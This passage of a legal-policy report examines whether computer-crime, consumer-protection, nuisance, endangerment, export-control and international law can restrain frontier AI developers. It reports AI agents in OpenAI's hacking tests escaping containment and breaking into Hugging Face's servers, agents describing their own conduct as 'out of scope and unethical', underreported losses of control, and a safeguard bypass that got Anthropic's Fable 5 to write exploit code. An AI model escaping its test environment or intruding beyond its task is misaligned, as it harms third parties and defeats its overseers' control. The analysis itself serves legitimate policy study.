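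| 1030(a)(5)(A) | Knowingly caused the transmission of a program, code or command | Damage that the accused intended |
| 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | Damage that the accused caused recklessly |
| 1030(a)(5)(C) | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | Damage and loss, whether or not the accused foresaw them |

Prosecutors could prove most of these elements fairly easily. Nobody had authorised the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers, and the agents obtained information there. "Damage" includes any impairment of a system's integrity, which probably covers taking control of parts of it. "Loss" includes the cost of responding.

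The main difficulty in a criminal prosecution would be proving intent. AI agents are not legal persons, so a prosecutor cannot charge them, and a company ordinarily commits a federal crime through its employees. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers. According to Mondaq, no court has yet decided how to assess intent when an AI system carries out an intrusion.

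The complaint cites METR's finding that some agents described their conduct in their reasoning as "out of scope and unethical". Those records would look like a confession if a person had written them, but they show what an employee knew only if an employee was reading them at the time.

Criminal law already covers people who commit crimes through someone who cannot be guilty. An adult who sends a small child to steal, for example, is guilty of the theft. But that adult intended the theft, whereas OpenAI told its agents to complete a test and intended them to stay within it.

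The commentary on Mondaq cites two precedents for holding a company liable anyway. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-replicating program had spread through university, government and military computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a judge allowed a claim over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged a car's system. These cases help less than the commentary suggests, because both defendants intended the access even though they misjudged the damage. Morris designed his program to enter other people's computers and Porsche chose to send the update, whereas OpenAI can say that it never intended the access.

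The recklessness provision, section 1030(a)(5)(B), has the same limitation because it requires intentional access and applies recklessness only to the damage. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI disregarded a known risk when it tested skilled hacking agents without their usual safeguards in an imperfectly sealed environment. But if OpenAI was merely reckless about whether its agents would get out, it did not commit this offence. Congress could close that gap by making it a crime to recklessly cause unauthorised access.

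Repeated escapes could make it easier to prove a guilty state of mind. Lawyers often treat a person who is practically certain that something will happen as knowing that it will. Suppose a company learns that 1 per cent of its test runs end in a break-in and then does another 500. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one more break-in is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99 per cent. A prosecutor could argue that the company knowingly caused the next break-in.

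Courts tend to resist such statistical arguments. A firm that builds hundreds of bridges may be almost certain that a worker will eventually die, but prosecutors do not charge it with knowingly killing him. Most of the Act's offences also require intention, which is usually harder to prove than knowledge. Still, a company that has documented dozens of escapes cannot easily claim that the next one surprised it. The alleged restart on 7 July is therefore more damaging to OpenAI than the first escape. If Anthropic's account is right, its mistake looks careless rather than intentional.

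Section 1030(g) also lets victims sue for compensation and a court order. Usually they must show at least $5,000 of loss within a year, and Hugging Face's response probably cost more than that. But they must also prove a violation of the Act, including its intent element. The section also rules out claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software, and OpenAI would probably argue that this exclusion covers a claim about badly contained agents.

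Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. The order cannot change the elements of the crime. Mondaq advises developers to record why they relaxed a safeguard, how they planned to contain the model and who approved the decision, since such a record can answer a charge of recklessness. The threat of prosecution may therefore make testing somewhat more careful even if no case reaches court.

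### The lawsuit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. Its complaint relies on California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes access to it. This wording suits the case better than the federal Act's because it requires knowledge rather than intent and expressly covers causing access.

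LASST alleges that OpenAI employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*), and it still has to prove that state of mind. A person is wilfully blind if he believes that something is very probably true and deliberately avoids finding out. LASST points to OpenAI's decisions to switch off safeguards and to give agents tasks that they could not solve as intended. Those decisions suggest that OpenAI took a serious risk, but they do not by themselves prove that anyone deliberately avoided learning the truth. The events of early July may be better evidence, depending on what OpenAI's staff concluded when they took the compromised software offline.

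LASST also cites section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which Assembly Bill 316 added to bar the defence that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI therefore cannot use that defence, but a claimant must still prove every element of the claim, including the missing knowledge. The section also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and OpenAI's agents did not hack LASST.

LASST could not sue directly under the computer-crime statute, which gives that right only to the owner or lessee of the computer or data. It sued instead under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private claimant challenge an unlawful business practice if the claimant lost money or property because of the practice. LASST says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators, civil-society groups and the public about the breach. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California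 Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. OpenAI can reply that an AI safety group would have spent its time on such briefings anyway.

LASST sued OpenAI after its founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided that "somebody" should. Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, had indicated that it would not sue, and Nvidia had agreed to buy it, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). A victim may have good commercial reasons not to sue an important company in its own industry, so computer-crime law is a weak safeguard if it depends on victims to enforce it.

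LASST asks the court for an injunction rather than damages. The order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorisation, including through its agents, and from engaging in unfair practices that threaten serious public harm. The ban on access would add little, because the law already forbids unauthorised access and LASST would have to prove knowledge again after the next escape. An order that specified how OpenAI must isolate and monitor its tests would be more useful. Whitmer hopes an injunction would lead the whole industry to change its methods, and he thinks the same legal theory would cover other developers' incidents.

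OpenAI calls the breach serious but says the lawsuit is "completely without merit". The court had not set a first hearing date by 1 October, according to Infobae's *Una ONG demandó a OpenAI por dejar que sus agentes de IA* (2026), and no ruling has been reported since.

### Florida's motion to stop new models

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, before the breach. The suit mainly accuses the company of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and harming children. On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues.

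Uthmeier's most far-reaching request is for the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails". In support, he cites the break-ins at Hugging Face, the Australian government and RubyGems, a service that distributes software. He also wants the court to stop OpenAI from advertising ChatGPT as safe, giving it human attributes or offering it to minors in Florida, according to National Law Review (2026).

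Florida's consumer-protection statute lets the attorney general seek an order against a company that is likely to break the law, so he doesn't have to wait for another incident. But the statute concerns unfair and deceptive trade, which limits its use against a dangerous model. For example, OpenAI could obey an order against false advertising by changing its advertisements without making the model safer.

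An order on guardrails would address the danger directly, but it would amount to a licensing system for one company, which Florida's legislature has not enacted. A Highlands County judge would have to decide who may approve OpenAI's guardrails and by what standard. OpenAI could also object that a Florida court should not control research in California. Uthmeier has a stronger case for an order restricting which new models OpenAI may offer in Florida.

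After the filing, OpenAI said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that it would work with states on industry-wide rules. The pause makes an urgent order look less necessary, although OpenAI could end it at any time.

In September a federal judge sent the suit back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). This is the latest known ruling, and it concerns only which court should hear the case. The motion for an injunction was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

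### California's suit and the other investigations

California's suit of 16 November has a better chance than LASST's of producing a useful order. An attorney general can sue under the Unfair Competition Law without having lost anything. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI assured the public it tested under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. According to SGGP, OpenAI also allegedly made public only 27 of the 80-odd losses of control that it reported to the state. If the state proves these claims, it can win on deception without showing that anyone intended a hack.

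The public-nuisance claim deals with the danger itself. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as health or safety, and a court can order whoever creates it to stop. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court used this doctrine against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing its dangers. Bonta argues that the danger of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. His claim is harder to make because much of the harm he fears from AI has not happened, whereas lead paint was already in people's houses. Courts elsewhere have also resisted extending the doctrine, and in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply it to an opioid maker.

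OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified. That may be true, but it does not answer the claim that OpenAI misled the public. In November several non-profits, including Public Citizen, brought similar claims against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, and asked for a halt to development of the most advanced models. No court has ruled on the merits of either case.

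In August fifteen attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to preserve all material about the breach, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company to find out whether its safety controls had violated consumer-protection law. On 14 October eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts, mainly over ChatGPT's effects on children and other vulnerable users. The states also want to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

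The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. It can act against a practice that is likely to cause substantial injury if consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury and the benefits do not outweigh it. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed the FTC to use this power against the hotel group Wyndham, whose weak security had let hackers steal customers' data. The FTC could plausibly use it next against an AI laboratory with weak containment, although the victims may be other companies and their users rather than the laboratory's own customers.

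The FTC would then have to say precisely what the laboratory must do. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring the medical-testing company LabMD to run a "reasonable" security programme, because the order was too vague to enforce. Writing a precise order is hard when experts disagree about how to contain capable agents. The FTC also generally cannot impose a civil penalty for a first violation of its basic ban on unfair and deceptive practices.

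Australia's response to the Medicare incident included a taskforce, according to Constantin. Australian prosecutors may find it easier than American ones to prove a guilty state of mind, because the federal Criminal Code allows a court to attribute intention or knowledge to a company whose culture encouraged, tolerated or led to an offence. An Australian prosecutor would allege something close to Bonta's description of OpenAI as a company that put growth before safety. The Code also covers hacking from abroad that produces a result in Australia. But prosecutors would still have to attribute the intrusion itself to the company through an employee, officer or agent, and "agent" probably does not include software.

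### Endangerment offences

Some criminal laws punish people for creating a danger, even if nobody gets hurt. Pennsylvania's offence of "risking catastrophe" dates from the 1970s but sounds as if it could apply to frontier AI. It is a felony to recklessly create a risk of catastrophe by using dangerous means, which include fire, explosives, poison gas, radioactive material and "any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage".

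A prosecutor would first have to prove that the AI system was such a means and that it created a real risk of catastrophe. A prosecution over the Hugging Face breach would probably fail this test, because the agents threatened data rather than lives. The charge would fit a company that let an untested model run a laboratory containing dangerous viruses.

The prosecutor would then have to prove recklessness, meaning that the people in charge consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and that this was a gross departure from how a reasonable person would behave. To convict the company as well, the prosecutor would generally have to show that its board or a senior manager authorised the conduct or recklessly tolerated it.

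In *Commonwealth v. Karetny* (2005), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court let prosecutors pursue this charge over a Philadelphia pier that had collapsed under a nightclub, killing three people. Prosecutors had evidence that the defendants kept the club open despite warnings about the pier. AI executives have publicly warned about their own products, which would help prove that they knew of the risk. But they would argue that AI's benefits justify the risk, and they could say that they took the same precautions as their competitors. A jury might hesitate to find that something every leading company does is a gross departure from reasonable conduct.

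A deeper obstacle, according to *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, is that American law tends to punish people who repeat roughly the same behaviour that has killed before, and avoids speculating about what might kill in future. Engineers who inspect a failing pier know from earlier collapses what will happen, but nobody can predict with comparable confidence what will happen with an AI system that might escape human control. Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI fits this pattern because it concerns a shooting that has already happened.

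Geography is another problem, because Pennsylvania generally requires some part of the crime to take place within the state, and a laboratory in San Francisco that creates a risk to the whole world may not meet that requirement. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has no general offence of reckless endangerment. A Pennsylvania bill, HB 1533, would amend the state's criminal code to add liability for deploying AI systems, but it has been in committee since May 2025, according to BillTrack50's *PA HB1533* (2025).

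### The six questions

| Law | Whom it binds | When it applies | What it demands | Hazards | Who enforces it | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Any person or company with the required intent | Any stage, once an intrusion occurs | Do not hack | Intrusions into computers | Federal prosecutors and victims | Computers in the US and many abroad |
| California's computer-crime statute | Anyone who knowingly causes unauthorised access | Any stage, once an intrusion occurs | Do not hack or knowingly cause it | Intrusions into computers | Prosecutors and victims; others through the Unfair Competition Law | Mainly conduct or computers in California |
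| Consumer-protection law | Businesses | Any stage in principle; little tested before release | Do not deceive or treat people unfairly | Any hazard the company misdescribes; some unfair dangers | FTC, state attorneys general, some private claimants | Business that affects the state's or country's consumers |
| Public nuisance | Whoever creates or contributes to the nuisance | While the danger continues | Stop or repair it | Threats to public health or safety; AI untested | Mainly public authorities | Varies by state |
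| Pennsylvania's "risking catastrophe" | People, and companies through their senior managers | Before harm | Do not recklessly risk a catastrophe | Widespread injury or damage; AI untested | State prosecutors | Conduct sufficiently connected to Pennsylvania |

The hacking laws require an intrusion, so they do not cover some of the worst hazards. A developer that carelessly trains a model capable of designing a pathogen has not broken into anyone's computer. To act before an outbreak, a prosecutor would have to rely on an endangerment offence, and an attorney general on nuisance or a misleading statement about safety. A developer that described the danger honestly could defend itself against a deception claim, and could go on training the model unless a court accepted one of the other theories, which are untested.

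## Checking export controls

In June 2026 the US government used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models within hours. By contrast, none of the lawsuits and investigations over the OpenAI break-ins has yet produced an order that changes how a developer works. But Congress wrote export-control law to keep American goods and know-how from certain foreign recipients, and the government can use it to force a model's withdrawal without making the model any safer.

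### How American export law works

The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover "dual-use" items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. Items include physical products, software and "technology", which here means information needed to develop, produce or use something else. Most American exports need no licence. An exporter needs one if BIS's control list restricts the item for that destination, or if the exporter knows that the buyer has a forbidden purpose, such as building missiles.

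An export can happen without anything crossing a border. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague, the regulations treat this as an export to China, known as a "deemed export". US citizens, permanent residents and refugees do not count as foreign persons under this rule, but an employee on an ordinary work visa does.

Export controls exempt published software and technology. A developer that puts its model's weights online for anyone to download therefore needs no licence, even though this spreads the model more widely than a sale would.

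BIS normally adds a control by publishing a rule. To act faster, it can send a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The letter takes effect at once, without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop particular sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and has often followed them with a general rule. Wilfully disobeying a letter is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

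### The control on model weights that never took effect

The Biden administration tried to control frontier models directly in January 2025, a week before it left office. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that BIS would have denied licences for most countries by default. The rule also covered weights that foreign companies trained on certain American chips. It exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best published one. BIS believed that no model yet met the criteria.

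Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, so the control on weights never bound anyone in practice.

The AI Diffusion Rule was still law, though unenforced, when Commerce wrote to Anthropic. BIS formally rescinded it only in November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes the May 2025 announcement as a plan, with formal rescission still to come. But Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on retaking office, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* dates the rescission to May 2025.

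### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that block dangerous requests, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials.

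At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter required a licence to export either model to any country or to any foreign person "wherever located". This included foreigners inside the United States, even Anthropic's own foreign employees. In it, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models that night for everyone, including Americans.

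Lutnick's letter of 26 June let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. Fortune (2026) reported that the partners included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

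Anthropic had made promises in return. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also offers government testers early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. These promises are not licence conditions, because Anthropic no longer needs a licence. If the company broke them, Commerce's most obvious remedy would be to send another letter.

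### How dangerous the bypass was

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest statement of the government's case. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown that users could get past Fable's guardrails and obtain something like a working cyberweapon. By Sacks's account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort when the company refused.

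Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and mostly consisted of asking the model to find and fix flaws in a particular piece of software. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws as minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, and several less capable ones found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Anthropic's first statement did not mention that Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration.

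Anthropic has published more evidence than the government, but it ran the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result. If the comparison is right, the order kept very little from foreign attackers, who could have used Kimi instead. A universal bypass, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, would have been far more serious, and Anthropic says nobody had found one.

The order probably led to a safety improvement. Anthropic trained a new filter that, by the company's own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. But until 26 June, the order barred Anthropic's foreign researchers, including any who could have helped with the fix, from accessing the models.

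### Whether Commerce had the power

To justify the order, Commerce would have to show that the models are items under the regulations, that giving someone access to them counts as exporting them, and that the powers it cited cover all foreigners.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks that weights fit the regulations best because they are the technology itself. But people who use Fable online never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff, and the public could have kept using the model. The letter instead named the models as a whole. In a Mondaq commentary, the law firm Mayer Brown points out that technology must be necessary for developing, producing or using some other item, and that the letter did not identify such an item.

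Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could claim the exemption for widely distributed software. This defence looks weak, since Anthropic has distributed the model's answers but not the model itself. However, not distributing the model considerably helps Anthropic argue that giving users access to it is not an export.

### Whether access is an export

BIS had told industry for years that remote access was generally not an export. In a 2009 advisory opinion, it reasoned that a company renting out computing power ships no product, software or technology to the customer. In 2011 it advised that a cloud provider did not need deemed-export licences for the foreign technicians who maintained its systems, and it reaffirmed its general position in 2014. The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that foreigners could use software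 on an American server as long as they could not download it and received no code or controlled technology. An agency can change its position, but the letter to Anthropic did not explain why BIS had done so.

For people inside the United States, the regulations apply only if there is a "release" of technology or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not by itself a release. Harvard Law Review therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an exchange of prompts and answers as a release of the model.

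Commerce's best reply is that a rival could copy a model's abilities through distillation, by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But Harvard Law Review notes that programmers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the regulations do not count handing over a finished program as a deemed export. And because distillation takes so many questions, it would justify limits on bulk use more easily than a ban on every foreign customer.

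Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. If Fable gave a foreign user unpublished instructions for building a controlled weapon component, Anthropic would have released those instructions even though the model stayed on its servers. On this reading, export law would bind all American developers without any letter, and they could face civil liability even for unintentional violations. But this reading fits the June order badly, because the letter restricted every answer, including help with a cake recipe.

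The order looks legally weak as applied to ordinary users. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", but he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter and did not know which provisions it cited. He also thought it "far from clear" that remote use is an export, so he and Harvard Law Review disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

### The two provisions Commerce cited

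Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that an interagency review, with a chance for public comment, has identified as essential to national security. To control frontier models this way, Commerce would have to show that they had been through such a review.

The other, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of listed countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that Fable's reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for fearing such a risk, but finds no precedent for using the section to restrict every foreigner in the world. Commerce could answer that a narrower ban would have failed because a Russian officer can easily pose as a Canadian online. That argument is reasonable for anonymous accounts, but not for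 Anthropic's own employees, because the company knows who they are.

A neighbouring provision, section 744.6, would have avoided the argument over whether access counts as an export, because it restricts what Americans may do to support foreign weapons programmes and certain military-intelligence services, including by performing services. It already binds American developers. For example, if Anthropic knows that a customer abroad is using Claude to make a biological weapon, it must stop serving that customer. But section 744.6 would not have let Commerce cut off a law firm in Toronto.

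### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would explicitly add remote access to the activities that BIS can license and penalise. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Senate had not passed it by 17 November, ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reported, and it will lapse in early January if the Senate doesn't act.

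Critics of the June order argue that Congress would not need this bill if BIS already had the power. The bill is weak evidence of what a 2018 statute means, because only one chamber has passed it and legislators sometimes write bills to remove doubt. WilmerHale notes that BIS had lobbied for the bill, which is stronger evidence for the critics' view.

### The lawsuit and the November rule

Anthropic complied with the order and did not challenge it in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. The Californian company, which makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June because the shutdown had cut off its developers in Canada. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to set the order aside. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and restricted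 informational materials.

*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls. No court therefore ruled on whether access is an export. Another challenger would also find it hard to sue, because the 2018 Act exempts Commerce's decisions under it from most ordinary judicial review. That leaves mainly claims that the department exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution. A future order lasting only a few weeks could end before a judge decides either claim.

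BIS extended its control over remote access by regulation again on 19 November, when it published a rule on chip exports. A supplier now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide companies based in China or certain other countries with more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips supply. The licence requirement also applies when remote access is used to train or supply models for those companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

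The November rule does not settle the argument over Fable. It ties the licence to exported hardware, which is a more familiar use of export law than restricting access to a model on an American server. Even so, WilmerHale doubts that BIS has statutory authority for all of the rule. The rule may slow Chinese developers, but it does not require anyone to train models more safely.

### Stopping a model without a safety standard

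The June order shows that existing law can stop a model quickly. Commerce needed only a single letter, and the threat of prison made Anthropic obey before anyone had tested whether the letter was legal. A government that discovered a truly dangerous model could use the same method. The European Commission can also order a recall under the AI Act, but had not done so by the end of November.

Export controls would be a poor way to make developers manage risk beforehand, though. Neither the letter nor any published rule specified how well Fable had to resist misuse, so Anthropic could not have known before release what would satisfy Commerce. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also objects that the government did not restrict GPT-5.5, although the same technique worked on it. Lutnick later said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according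 to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. However, no statute requires developers to get Commerce's approval before releasing a model.

Export law also doesn't address the danger Americans pose to each other. If American citizens in Chicago used Fable to attack a hospital there, nobody would have exported anything. A developer that checked passports could have obeyed the June letter and still let American criminals use the model. The order also could not have stopped Anthropic's American staff from training a more dangerous successor or testing it carelessly.

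The law gives officials wide discretion over whom to restrict. By the time of the June order, Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, after refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, which encouraged suspicion that it was a punishment. That suspicion is hard to test because Commerce never had to defend its reasons before a judge. Amazon's finding was real, though, and Commerce lifted the order in less than three weeks. The law also lets officials do nothing, even if a company with better political connections released a much more dangerous model.

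The government's power also affects companies that never receive an order. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". No law required OpenAI to agree, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

Commerce could reduce the uncertainty without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS identify the technical features that concern it and publish a temporary control for all models that have them. Developers would then know the threshold in advance. The control would still concern foreign access, so a domestic safety rule would need another legal basis. Anthropic supports a statutory power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent and based on technical evidence.

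### The six questions

| Law | Whom it binds | When it applies | What it demands | Hazards | Who enforces it | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General export rules | Exporters of controlled items; Americans who support certain foreign weapons or intelligence work | Before an export or a release to a foreigner, at any stage of development | Obtain a licence or refrain | Foreign weapons programmes and military uses | Commerce; federal prosecutors for crimes | American items anywhere, and some foreign-made ones |
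| Is-informed letter | The company that receives it | From receipt | Obtain a licence for the named exports | Foreign misuse, as officials judge it | Commerce; federal prosecutors for crimes | Foreigners anywhere, if access is an export |
| November 2026 chip rule | Chip suppliers and data-centre operators | Before supply, and when the use changes | Obtain a licence above a computing threshold | Access to computing power by companies from China and certain other countries | Commerce | Covered chips worldwide |

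The June letter ended access to two models in every country at once, and no other government took part in the decision. This was possible only because Anthropic kept the models on servers it controlled. Other governments also have export controls, partly because weapons treaties and UN Security Council Resolution 1540 require them for weapons-related materials.

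## Checking what general international law requires of states

A government that can stop a dangerous model may have a duty to do so. No treaty expressly imposes that duty for frontier AI. Lawyers who think it exists derive it from general international law, which here means custom, general principles and the main human rights treaties. The duty would bind states directly and developers only through national law.

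Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, set out the argument in most detail. It has four steps:

1. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law. Where a threat is serious or irreversible, a state may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to put off protective measures.
2. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats to their lives, including threats from private companies.
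3. AI may threaten humanity with extinction. Experts disagree about how likely this is, but under the precautionary principle their disagreement does not excuse inaction.
4. States must therefore regulate AI to reduce the risk.

The article leaves open what the regulation should contain.

Völkerrechtsblog's *The “Responsibility to and for Progress” in International Law* explains that states may develop even high-risk technologies unless a rule restricts them, so anyone who claims that a state has a duty has to prove it. The article finds limits in the UN Charter and in human rights, and combines these into a "responsibility to and for progress". That responsibility includes promoting useful technology as well as restraining dangerous technology, so it gives little guidance to a government that has to choose between the two.

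### Whether precaution binds states

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under it, governments may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. Druzin and colleagues point out that states have since written precaution into treaties on climate, biodiversity, toxic chemicals and food safety. They infer from these treaties a general principle that also covers AI.

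The inference is doubtful. States that repeatedly put a principle into treaties may believe that it already binds them, or may do so because they believe it does not. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal body found that precaution, at least outside environmental law, "still awaits authoritative formulation". In 2006 a WTO panel reported that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as general law. Druzin and colleagues cite both rulings in their notes, but their conclusion is firmer than this evidence supports.

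The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, took a middle position on precaution in its July 2025 opinion on climate change. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) lists precaution among the principles that guide how states interpret and apply their other duties. On this approach, precaution does not create a duty by itself, but a state that already has a duty to prevent harm would breach it by disregarding "plausible indications of potential risks". This weaker premise can still support the argument for regulating AI, provided another rule creates the duty.

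Even lawyers who accept the principle disagree about its effect. Antônio Cançado Trindade, a former ICJ judge, thought it could oblige states to act. James Crawford, who also sat on the Court, described it as justifying regulation when the evidence is unclear. Even a principle that only permits regulation is somewhat useful, because a government that restricted imports of an AI product might have to defend itself in a trade dispute. In a 2001 asbestos case, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. The most demanding version of the principle would make developers prove that a model is safe before releasing it. Druzin and colleagues find this logical, since developers hold the information, but accept that it lacks enough international support.

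John McGinnis, an American law professor, objects that the benefits of AI are certain while experts disagree about whether it could end humanity. Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, nevertheless accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. McGinnis's objection has little force against a cheap measure, such as making developers test whether a model can help design pathogens, but much more against a ban on new models, which would also delay any medicines they might help discover. Precaution therefore supports some regulation but does not determine how much.

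The argument also depends on there being enough evidence of risk. Druzin and colleagues think the alarm of many leading experts is sufficient, and cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey doesn't show that those researchers are right. Still, "plausible indications" is a much lower standard than scientific consensus, and by the end of 2026 the UN's scientific panel had also warned of catastrophic harm, and agents had escaped from tests at two leading companies. The escapes are good evidence that laboratories can lose control of their systems, but much weaker evidence that this could end in extinction. A duty to prevent dangerous escapes is therefore easier to establish than the broader duty that Druzin and colleagues have in mind.

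### The duty to prevent harm across borders

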